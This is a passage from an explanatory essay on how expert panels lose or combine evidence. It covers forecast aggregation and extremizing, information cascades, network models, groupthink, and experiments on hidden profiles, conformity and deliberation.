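A clerk can recover the 86 percent from the three reports, without the experts meeting, if the clerk knows that they all started from 10 percent and that their evidence is independent. The clerk works out the strength of each piece of evidence and multiplies. But the reports do not show whether the evidence is independent. If all three experts read the same document, the right answer is 30 percent. If two read the same document and the third read a different one, it is about 62 percent.

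Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that ordinary averaging also violates Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Suppose one expert says 10 percent and another 50, and both then learn something that multiplies the odds by nine. They move to 50 and 90 percent, which average 70. But someone who started from their earlier average of 30 percent and learned the same thing would move to 79. Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds avoids this discrepancy. It gives 25 percent before the new evidence and 75 after it, whether the odds are combined before or after updating. It still does not recover the lost evidence, because the geometric mean of three identical odds is the same odds.

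### Extremizing

Forecasters partly correct for lost evidence by extremizing, which means moving the average further from the shared starting point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that this tends to work because every expert's forecast gives some weight to the starting point, but the combined forecast needs to count it only once.

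Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should estimate the chance at 2/3. If both see heads, the right estimate given both flips is 3/4, but their reports average 2/3. Moving the average one and a half times as far from 1/2, the best estimate before any flips, gives 3/4.

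How far to push the average depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Independent pieces of evidence add up on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). In the example of the three experts, the average should therefore end up three times as far from 10 percent on this scale if they saw three separate pieces, twice as far if two saw the same piece, and no further if all three did.

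Extremizing moves the average away from the starting point. An amount suited to experts with separate evidence will be too large when experts share evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that real experts often have similar training and use similar models. In their analysis, shared information reduces the best amount of extremizing and can even make it best to move the average toward the starting point.

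Pushing the average away from the wrong starting point does more damage, and several earlier methods push it away from 50 percent. If the three experts' clerk tripled the average's distance in log-odds from 50 percent instead of from 10 percent, the average would fall from 30 percent to about 7 percent, although the answer that uses all their evidence is 86 percent. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten. A 40 percent forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30 percent forecast, even though it is closer to 50 percent.

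Past forecasts can sometimes show how far a combined forecast should move from the average of the individual ones. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes two calibrated weather forecasters, meaning that when either reports some probability of rain, it rains on that fraction of days. Over three equal periods, one reports 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the other reports 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. For both to be calibrated, it must rain on two-thirds of the days in the first and last periods and never in the middle one, when both report 1/3. Someone could discover this by counting from a joint record, but not from a single pair of forecasts. The paper adds that the same pattern of calibrated forecasts can be consistent with many different correct ways of combining them.

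Despite these difficulties, modest extremizing is often worthwhile. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that in its model a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve the combined forecast than to worsen it. The paper measures extremity from one-half, so the result is more reliable for questions that start near even odds than for rare events. Lichtendahl and colleagues also fitted their own method to data on mortgage defaults and defective used cars, and found it more accurate than existing methods. However, they combined forecasts from algorithms, which are not subject to fatigue or reputational concerns as human experts are.

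Extremizing an average doesn't help when the experts' facts are informative only in combination. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. One engineer can see the first switch and another can see the second. Both report a 50 percent chance that the alarm will sound, so any average of their reports is also 50 percent, extremized or not. If they told each other the positions of their switches, both would know the answer for certain. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves guarantees for averaging and extremizing when evidence is substitutable, which roughly means that each expert's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the others'. The two switches are the opposite case, because the position of one is useful only to someone who also knows the position of the other.

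### Choosing in turn

Discussion can also lose evidence through cascades like the engineers', and a standard model shows how much this can reduce accuracy. People choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

The first person follows their own signal. The second does too, because a signal that conflicts with the first person's choice carries equal weight. The first two choices therefore reveal two signals. If they match, they outweigh the third person's own signal, so the third person copies them, as does everyone after that. If they differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

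If each person's own judgment is right with probability 2/3, both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they differ with probability 4/9. Everyone after the first pair that agrees copies its choice, so a wrong cascade starts with probability (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9), or 1/5. A long line of people choosing in turn is therefore right 80 percent of the time, about as often as a majority of five independent voters. If 101 people voted separately, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

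Small changes to the model can greatly affect how often the group is right. Bikhchandani and colleagues also analyse a version in which people whose evidence is balanced toss a coin. Some of them then copy the person before them instead of revealing their own signal, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7, or about 29 percent. The group does better if its members trust their own evidence slightly too much. It can do worse if one member is slightly better informed. If the first person's signal is a little more accurate than everyone else's, the second person defers immediately, and the whole line is right only about 67 percent of the time. A public report that is slightly more reliable than each person's private signal has the same effect, so an organisation takes this risk when it circulates a draft estimate before asking for opinions.

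One old remedy is for senior people to speak last, which would have put Karl last in the engineers' meeting. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still do.

Another remedy is to ask for finer answers. Cascades arise in the model because a choice between two options hides how close the decision was. If people can give any number, and even a slight change in their evidence changes that number, later speakers can work out what each earlier one knew. Asking the engineers for a percentage instead of "safe" or "unsafe" would help, provided they did not round heavily and each understood how the others had reached their figures.

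Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in one knows that it rests on little more evidence than a single person has, so one new public fact can break it. Conformity from fear of punishment is harder to break, since new facts do not remove the punishment. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that a group will eventually reach the right answer if there is always some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to outweigh everyone before them. Panels of five or ten people may finish long before that happens.

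### When only dissenters present their evidence

People in a cascade never show one another their evidence. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a discussion in which people share evidence only when they disagree with the majority. Each fact in a fixed stock favours one of two options, and the better option is defined as the one that more facts favour. Each person starts with a random selection of facts and supports the option that more of those facts favour. In each round, everyone who disagrees with the majority discloses all their facts for their own side. Everyone then absorbs the new facts and votes again. The discussion ends when nobody disagrees with the majority or the dissenters have no new facts to share.

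Bauer and Haret's three-person example can be applied to the hospital. Five facts favour replacing the generator and four favour keeping it, so replacing it is the better choice. Three engineers each know three of these facts. The first two each know two facts for replacing it and one for keeping it, so they vote to replace it. The third knows one for replacing it and two for keeping it, and votes to keep it, so the initial majority is right.

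The dissenter now discloses both facts for keeping the generator, which are new to the other two engineers. Those two now each have two facts for replacing it and three for keeping it, so they change their minds. All three agree on the worse option, and the discussion ends. The two who changed their minds never mentioned their facts for replacing the generator, because they were in the majority when the discussion began and had changed sides by the time it ended.

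This is nearly the reverse of the failure that worries Solomon, because the group loses the majority's evidence rather than the dissenter's. It does so even though the dissenter speaks freely, the others listen and respond to evidence, and nobody conforms out of fear or politeness.

Bauer and Haret's theorem shows what happens in very large groups. Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse one, and each person starts with an odd number of them, which rules out ties. The initial majority is almost certain to be right. The minority, however, is so large that its members together hold all 40 facts for the worse option, and in the first round they disclose every one. What follows depends on how much each person knew at the start:

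- With fewer than 40 facts each, nobody has enough evidence to withstand the disclosure. Everyone switches to the worse option, and the discussion ends there.
- With between 41 and about 65, most people switch, but a few hold out. They are now the dissenters, and together they hold all 60 facts for the better option. They disclose them, and everyone switches back.
- With more than about 68, most people keep their original view, and the majority stays right throughout.

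The theorem does not determine the outcome between the last two ranges. In general, the disaster happens whenever people start with no more facts than the total number that favour the worse option.

Bauer and Haret concede that this bad range is perhaps the more realistic one, since few people study 40 percent of the evidence before forming an opinion. Contrary to the usual case for discussion, the theorem implies that in this range, talking changes a vote from almost certain to be right to almost certain to be wrong.

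The result depends heavily on who discloses what. In Bauer and Haret's model, members of the majority do not argue back, as they usually would in a real group. People who hear 40 facts on one side and none on the other do not suspect that they have heard only half the story, as real people might. All facts carry equal weight, and nobody can reject one as false or irrelevant. The procedure in effect favours whichever side starts out behind, because its supporters are the ones who speak. In simulations that varied how easy each side's facts were to find, groups with small initial selections therefore did much better when facts for the better option were somewhat harder to find, since its supporters then began as the minority.

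Bauer and Haret recommend letting discussions run for more rounds. This helps in the middle range, where stopping after one round would leave the group with the wrong answer. It doesn't help people who start with few facts, because they are unanimous after the first round. A chair would address the problem more directly by asking everyone, including people who agreed with the majority, for their evidence on both sides.

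### Who hears from whom

In some models, people repeatedly replace their estimate with the average of their own and those they hear. Zollman explains that under weak assumptions everyone eventually agrees, but people with more connections have more influence on the result, whether or not they know more. If all five engineers hear one another, they reach the mean of 16 percent. If the other four talk only to Karl, his estimate of 5 percent counts two and a half times as much as each of theirs, and the group settles on about 13.5 percent. Ruth's estimate of 40 percent then has less influence, although her evidence is the same.

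In these models people only combine what they already know. Scientists also choose what to find out next, and too much communication can lead them to stop looking. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. It is in fact better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it.

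If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one falls to 0.46, and all of them go back to the old treatment. The old treatment is already well understood, and further work on it reveals nothing about the new one, so they abandon the better treatment for good, even though they all share data honestly and reason correctly from it. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another test, which might have corrected the mistake.

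Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In one pattern, each researcher saw the results of only two neighbours in a ring, and in another everyone saw all the results. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring was more likely to settle on the better treatment, but the fully connected group was much faster. Bad luck in one part of the ring did not discourage everyone at once, so someone usually kept testing the new treatment. This gives some support to Solomon's view that a field benefits from keeping several theories alive, though only for a community still gathering evidence.

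Zollman believed that the ranking of the networks would stay the same whatever parameter values the model used. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested a much wider range of values and found that the benefit of sparser networks usually disappeared. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent and above. The advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer trials per round, and smaller in bigger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right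 every time but took 1,977 rounds.

Restricting communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, the group is small and the data are scarce. In a later review, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is, and that preserving diversity slows agreement. Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better ways to get the same benefit. Researchers can require more data before they give up on a theory, or some of them can keep testing one that looks unpromising. Either way, someone keeps gathering evidence about the less popular theory, and everyone can see the results.

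## Case histories and experiments in which groups lose information

The models describe ways a discussion could lose evidence. Researchers have studied historical decisions and run experiments to find out whether real discussions do. The historical decisions had high stakes, but nobody controlled the conditions. Experiments allow that control, though most participants have been students with little to lose.

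### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. Janis wanted to learn how President Kennedy and a group of very able advisers could have approved such a plan, so he read hundreds of documents on this and other American failures.

The Bay of Pigs plan depended on several false assumptions. Kennedy's group believed that the United States could hide its part in the invasion, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, and that Castro's army was weak enough for a small brigade to hold a beachhead against it. They also thought Castro wasn't clever enough to put down the uprisings they expected to follow. According to Janis, none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about their low opinion of Castro and his forces.

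Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected strongly in a memorandum to Kennedy and to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. Three officials outside the group also objected, but Rusk never passed their objections on. The president asked more sceptical questions than almost anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately without asking whether anyone else shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked the members in turn for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger.

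A secret ballot would have recorded Schlesinger's opposition, which Kennedy already had in writing, but not the views of the three outsiders, who would not have been given a vote.

Janis drew eight symptoms of groupthink from such episodes. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. They pressure doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the group, as Rusk did.

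Janis thought that cohesion was the main cause of groupthink and that friendlier, more loyal groups of policy makers were in greater danger. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of research on the theory (Esser, 1998), lists the other causes Janis named in his books: isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a preferred solution, the lack of a methodical procedure, members with the same ideology, stress from outside threats, and low self-esteem.

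In 1962 Kennedy and largely the same advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis much more successfully. Janis credited changes in how they worked, and used these changes and the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, as models for nine recommendations:

- The leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism too.
- The people who set up the group do not say at the start what they want it to conclude.
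- Several groups under different leaders work on the same question.
- Members discuss the problem with trusted colleagues elsewhere and report their reactions.
- Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members.
- At least one member argues against the majority as a devil's advocate.
- The group spends a long session on its rivals' warning signals and possible intentions.
- It sometimes splits into subgroups under different chairs, which then compare results.
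- After a provisional agreement, it holds a "second-chance" meeting to hear remaining doubts.

Using several groups comes closest to aggregation because the groups reach their answers separately. Most of the other remedies are meant to improve a single discussion. Janis acknowledged that they could prolong debate in an emergency, cause anger and increase the risk of leaks.

### Choosing cases after they have failed

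Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly and compared them with only two successes, so his comparison cannot show that cohesion is dangerous. If nine in ten cabinets are cohesive, about nine in ten disasters will come from cohesive cabinets even if cohesion makes no difference.

Esser describes a later reanalysis of Janis's cases by the psychologist Clark McCauley, in which the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, a leader who promoted one solution, and like-minded members. McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, then chose carefully among the military options. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink but not the second. Together with Janis's other cases, this made eight decisions. Cohesion did not predict groupthink, since the group was cohesive in all eight but only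 six counted as groupthink.

McCauley also concluded that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members had agreed in public without being convinced in private. Janis had distinguished groupthink from that kind of conformity, so his best-known case may not be a good example of it.

Knowing the outcome also changes how a historian reads the record. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, an intelligence officer told Admiral Kimmel, the commander there, that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be sailing round Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu. Janis treats the laughter as a characteristic sign of groupthink, but the joke would have been forgotten if the carriers had been in port in Japan.

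Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same case. One found all eight symptoms of groupthink in President Carter's decision to try to rescue American hostages in Iran. Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who used a more systematic method, found that the decision did not fit the groupthink pattern. The same facts can also support other explanations. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that a "runaway norm" was at work in both the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Watergate scandal.

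Some historical studies are more careful. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. Decision processes with more defects, such as a poor search for information, usually led to worse outcomes for American interests. This supports Janis's advice about procedure, although a very difficult crisis could cause both a hurried process and a bad result. Tetlock and colleagues compared ten decisions and found that the pursuit of agreement was strongly linked to faulty procedures but only weakly linked to cohesion. Both studies still relied on accounts by people who knew the outcomes.

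### Testing cohesion in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can vary a group's cohesion while keeping its task the same. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink. Some of the experimenters made groups more cohesive by putting friends together, by telling strangers that their personalities matched, or by offering a reward to the best group.

The results gave little support to Janis's view of cohesion. Two of the studies found no effect of cohesion. In another, by Carrie Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that if they performed badly, trainees would watch a video of their meeting. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but so did less cohesive groups under little threat.

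Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in a 1994 meta-analysis and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. Their data did not rule out that cohesion harms decisions in large groups held together by members' liking for one another rather than by commitment to the task. Won-Woo Park's 1990 review had found that most studies only partly supported groupthink theory, with each testing some of its supposed causes against some of its effects.

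The evidence about leaders is better. In four studies, groups with a directive or power-seeking leader mentioned fewer facts, considered fewer solutions, or both. Leana's groups tended to accept a directive leader's solution even though members privately agreed with it less. The decision rule may matter too. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups required to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups allowed to decide by majority. However, the citizens who wrote a common statement on nuclear power showed no systematic sign of extra pressure.

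These experiments do not rule out a danger in cohesive groups outside the laboratory, because students who have just been told that their personalities match are very different from a cabinet that has worked together for years. Measurement was also poor. One questionnaire's separate scales for the eight symptoms had reliabilities from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that the questions on a scale were perfectly consistent with each other.

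Researchers also disagree about what would confirm the theory. Aldag and Fuller require all of its causes and symptoms, while Esser thinks a large majority may be enough. The looser standard makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any bad meeting will show several of the symptoms. According to Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011), researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. For now, a panel has more reason to worry about a chair who announces a view early than about members who like one another.

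### Asch's lines and a single ally

Schlesinger might have spoken up if he had known that three other officials shared his doubts. Asch's experiments, which Deutsch and Gerard later adapted, are relevant because some of them gave the lone dissenter an ally.

Asch seated one student with a group of others who were secretly working for him. They gave their answers to the line-matching task aloud, and the student answered last or next to last. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that 123 students went along with the majority on 36.8 percent of the trials in which all the others gave the same wrong answer. About a quarter of the students never went along.

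One person giving a wrong answer had almost no effect on the students. Two produced errors on 13.6 percent of trials and three on 31.8 percent, but larger majorities added little. When one other person answered correctly, students gave in only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. If this partner later joined the majority, errors rose to about the same level as with a unanimous group.

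Students' errors fell to 9 percent even when the one person who disagreed with the majority gave an answer further from the truth. Much of the pressure therefore came from unanimity, and any dissent made it easier for students to report what they saw. This supports Janis's advice to appoint a devil's advocate, though Asch's students believed the dissenter was sincere, whereas panel members know that an appointed advocate is playing a part.

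As in Deutsch and Gerard's version, Asch's students had nothing to learn from the others' answers. Working experts often learn from their colleagues, so they might move toward the majority more often than the students did, and more often with good reason. The experiments show that some people will publicly deny something obvious when everyone else in the group denies it, but they can't show how much of the agreement on an expert panel arises this way.

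### Facts that only one member knows

Asch's students each had all the information they needed, whereas experts often have different pieces of the relevant information. The usual argument for letting experts talk is that they can combine what they know, and hidden-profile experiments test whether they do.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all 11 are equally convincing. The three people know the following facts:

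| | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a4, a5 | a1, a6, a7 |
| Facts for B | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |

Each group member knows three facts favoring option A and four favoring option B, and so prefers B. The four facts for B are the same for everyone, but together the members know seven for A, so they would choose A if they shared everything they knew.

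Groups may fail to pool what their members know even when no one suppresses anything. Suppose each member of a group of four has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30 percent chance of coming up. A fact that all four know goes unmentioned only if all four leave it out, so its chance of coming up is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Stasser and Titus also expected people to mention facts that supported the option they already preferred, which would make facts against that option less likely to come up.

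In their experiment, groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions of the candidates. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the members together had the full descriptions. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

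Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read all the information, 83 percent chose candidate A, compared with only 18 percent of the 38 groups whose information was divided among members. Discussion did not correct the misleading first impressions. In the groups whose information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 percent of members before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Afterwards, members also remembered more of the good points of the candidate they chose, most of which they had all read beforehand.

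These results seriously challenge the idea that discussion naturally brings private information into the open, but they do not show that aggregation would have done better. Before the discussion, fewer than a quarter of the members of the divided groups preferred A, so a secret vote would usually have chosen the wrong candidate too. In the example in the table, B would win by three votes to none. The voters would overcount the four facts for B because all three know them. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect successful discussion to reduce this error.

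In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found the same difficulty in a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more of the information they had in common than of the information only one member had, and groups that mentioned more of the latter made better decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had found something similar when three-person groups chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

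People may not use a fact even after they hear it. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) first gave people misleading information, then the remaining facts, without a real group discussion. Most still failed to find the best option, because they judged the new information in a way that favoured their first preference. A chair who collects every relevant fact may therefore also need to keep members from forming a firm preference before they have heard all the facts. This complicates the advice to ask for private first answers, which preserve early doubts but might also commit people to early mistakes.

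Groups can make better decisions when their members disagree at the start. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 135 three-person groups, who chose among four job candidates. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, the group hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did better, even when nobody favoured the best candidate, and did best when one member did. They also discussed the information more intensively.

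Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but they did not find that it did. When they divided members' preferences between the two weaker candidates, only two of 17 groups chose A. The later experiment was much larger and deserves more weight, but the difference suggests that disagreement does not always help. The later experiment also supports a different claim from Solomon's. She values dissent even when nobody discusses it, whereas dissent in that experiment helped because it led people to examine more of the evidence.

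The instructions a group receives and how well its members know each other matter too. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, asked students to discuss a murder mystery. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve it were more likely to find the culprit than groups that thought they could only make a judgment. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups of three strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when important clues were unshared. Members who knew each other pooled their information, while strangers tended to combine their opinions. This is some evidence against the view that friendly groups are most likely to lose information.

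Devil's advocacy, one of Janis's remedies, has also had some success. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used it made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the unshared facts are harder to put together.

Experimenters build hidden profiles so that members' first impressions favour the wrong option. Nobody knows how often that happens on real panels, so the studies' failure rates do not estimate how often experts choose badly. Stasser and Titus also took the descriptions away before the discussion, so their students had to rely on memory, while working experts can bring their documents. Experts may also know who specialises in what, and so whom to ask. But they have far more to read than 16 points about each of three candidates,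 and their meetings may be too short to cover it. The experiments show that people can talk in good faith and still leave decisive facts unused, which is reason enough for a panel to ask each member what they know that others may not.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied groups whose members could not communicate with each other. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and seated them in separate cubicles. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Between estimates, they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing about the others' answers. They earned money for estimates close to the truth but not for agreeing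 with each other.

How accurate the first estimates looked depended on the kind of average used. There had been 198 murders. The ordinary mean of the estimates was 838 because a few people guessed enormous numbers, while the geometric mean, which limits the effect of such guesses, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to judge the groups' accuracy.

Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not change significantly. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true answer lay closer to the edge of their range than to the middle. Students who saw others' estimates became more confident in their answers than those who did not. The researchers concluded that even this mild influence had undermined the wisdom of the crowd.

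If anything, the groups' collective error fell slightly, although the word "undermined" suggests that their averages became worse. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), Simon Farrell reanalysed the data and found that individual students' estimates improved when they saw the others' answers. He also argued that the students' confidence rose along with their accuracy, which makes the extra confidence look less like an illusion.

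In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues accepted that individuals could improve and explained why with an identity. The average squared error of the individuals' estimates equals the squared error of the mean estimate plus the variance of the estimates. If the mean stays the same and the estimates move closer together, the average squared error must fall.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and three people guess 4, 10 and 16. Their mean is 10 and their average squared error is 28. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 9, 10 and 11. The mean is still 10, but the average squared error falls to about 4.7. Two guesses are much closer to the right answer and the third is unchanged. But the first three guesses lay on both sides of the right answer, and the new ones are all too low. A manager who sees only the new guesses could badly misjudge how uncertain the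 group should be.

Farrell is therefore right about what the students gained, and Lorenz and colleagues are right about the danger to an outsider who treats the final estimates as 12 independent opinions. The reply adds that students learned their rewards only after stating their confidence. That does not make their confidence unreasonable, because they could still expect to improve by considering what 11 other people thought. An organisation can avoid much of the danger to outsiders by keeping the first estimates and reporting their spread with the final answer.

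*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and found the same difference between individuals and groups. In each trial, one group answered one question. Some groups saw only numbers, some used text chat and some talked face to face. Estimates moved closer together in 90 percent of the trials. Individuals usually became more accurate, even when the group's average became less accurate. By the same identity, individuals improve on average as long as the squared error of the mean rises by less than the variance falls.

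The success of such a discussion thus depends on who will use the result. Better individual estimates are a gain if each scientist will act on their own belief, but a government that uses only the panel's average benefits only if that average also improves. Pilgrim and Becker's model predicts that the average will get worse when people with typical opinions have more influence than people with accurate ones.

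The Zurich students had only a vague idea of the answers, so they had good reason to follow one another. Lorenz and colleagues report that the harmful statistical effects were weaker for easier questions and for more confident people, so specialists working in their own field might converge less. But specialists also face pressures, such as a senior colleague's authority, that the experiment could not measure because the students worked in cubicles.

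Higher personal stakes do not necessarily prevent groups from losing information. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), people who could see others' estimates moved toward the group's average when the experimenters paid them for their own accuracy, which made the group's combined estimate less accurate. When paid for the group's accuracy instead, they kept more varied opinions and the combined estimate improved.

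## Experiments in which discussion improves judgment

The Zurich students could see one another's estimates but could not explain them. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015, researchers let 5,180 audience members talk to one another, and their collective answers improved (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*).

### Averaging the answers of small groups

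The speaker, one of the researchers, asked eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each answer privately. The audience then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who recorded the group's answers but stayed out of the discussion. The groups discussed four of the eight questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private and could give answers that differed from their group's.

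The researchers obtained complete records from 280 groups, totaling 1,400 people. On the questions the groups discussed, the average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers.

Twenty people can beat 1,400 in this way when the crowd shares a bias, because averaging does not reduce a shared bias. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* gives an example from a question the groups did not discuss. There were 134 Roman emperors, but the audience's average guess was 19.5, perhaps because people thought only of the famous ones.

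Suppose individual answers to a question are 10 too low on average and typically scatter by 12 around that average. The mean of 1,400 independent answers will still be about 10 off, and the mean of five will typically be about 11 off. Now suppose discussion reduces the bias to 4, but the groups' answers scatter by 10. One group's answer will typically be about 11 off, no better than the mean of five independent answers. The mean of four groups' answers will typically be only about 6 off, because their scatter partly cancels out.

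The results in Buenos Aires followed this pattern. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten first answers, but the average of three groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 15. The groups' agreed answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together and moved the groups' answers further apart, which Navajas and colleagues connect with polarisation. That movement could harm a single committee's judgment, but the researchers could average the answers of groups that had moved in different directions.

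The design therefore combines the two procedures that Solomon contrasts. People deliberate within their group, but the groups never talk to one another, so their answers remain separate enough to be worth aggregating. Averaging the revised private answers of one person from each group gave 26 percent less error than averaging those of whole groups. The average of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the average of the entire auditorium's first answers.

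A company with 20 engineers could copy this by holding four separate meetings. The hospital has only five engineers, so it would get one group answer. The auditorium results give little reason to expect that answer to be more accurate than the average of five private estimates.

Second thoughts alone do not explain the improvement, since on the questions that nobody discussed, revising the answers reduced the error of their average by less than 3 percent. The researchers also combined each group's first answers using seven rules, including the median and weighting by confidence, and the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the results of every rule. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 students, the students said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. However, the five people in each group had only one minute to argue, and Stafford would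 like another research team to repeat the study.

### Working out a new answer together

Two of the original researchers later joined a follow-up study, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 500 people into groups of four in online chatrooms, which provided transcripts of the discussions. This time even single groups had about 40 percent less error than the average of their members' first answers. That is more encouraging for a hospital with one panel, though the participants had an incentive to be accurate and the questions were still general knowledge.

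One group had to estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. Someone compared it to a building of about 20 floors, and someone else suggested ten steps per floor, which made 200. Another member thought 15 steps per floor was more realistic, which made 300. The group found that too high and settled on 250. The right answer is 206, so the first calculation was the closest. But the group had stopped combining its original guesses and was reasoning from what its members knew about buildings.

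Trained raters scored each conversation for reasoning that broke the problem into parts and for the simpler practice of sharing and combining first guesses. Groups that broke the problem into parts tended to make smaller errors, although the correlation was weak (−0.20). The researchers then assigned 60 new groups to one method or the other. Groups told to break the problem down were more accurate, but the difference was again modest. In a third experiment, people who broke problems down together improved more than people who did so alone.

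According to ScienceAlert, the researchers caution that they tested only numerical estimates. Their results still suggest changing the questions a chair asks a panel. Asking each member for a percentage encourages the group to combine guesses, while asking what would have to go wrong for the generator to fail gives Ruth a reason to mention her log.

### Exchanging numbers through a network

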